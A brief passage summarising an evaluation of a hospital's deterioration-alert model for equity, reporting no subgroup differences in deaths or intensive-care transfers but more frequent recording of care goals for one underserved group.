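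Checking predictions alone is not enough, because staff may respond to the same alert differently for different patients. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* describes an evaluation of a hospital's deterioration alerts that also covered care processes and outcomes. The evaluation detected no subgroup differences in deaths or transfers to intensive care, but staff recorded the care goals of one underserved group notably more often.
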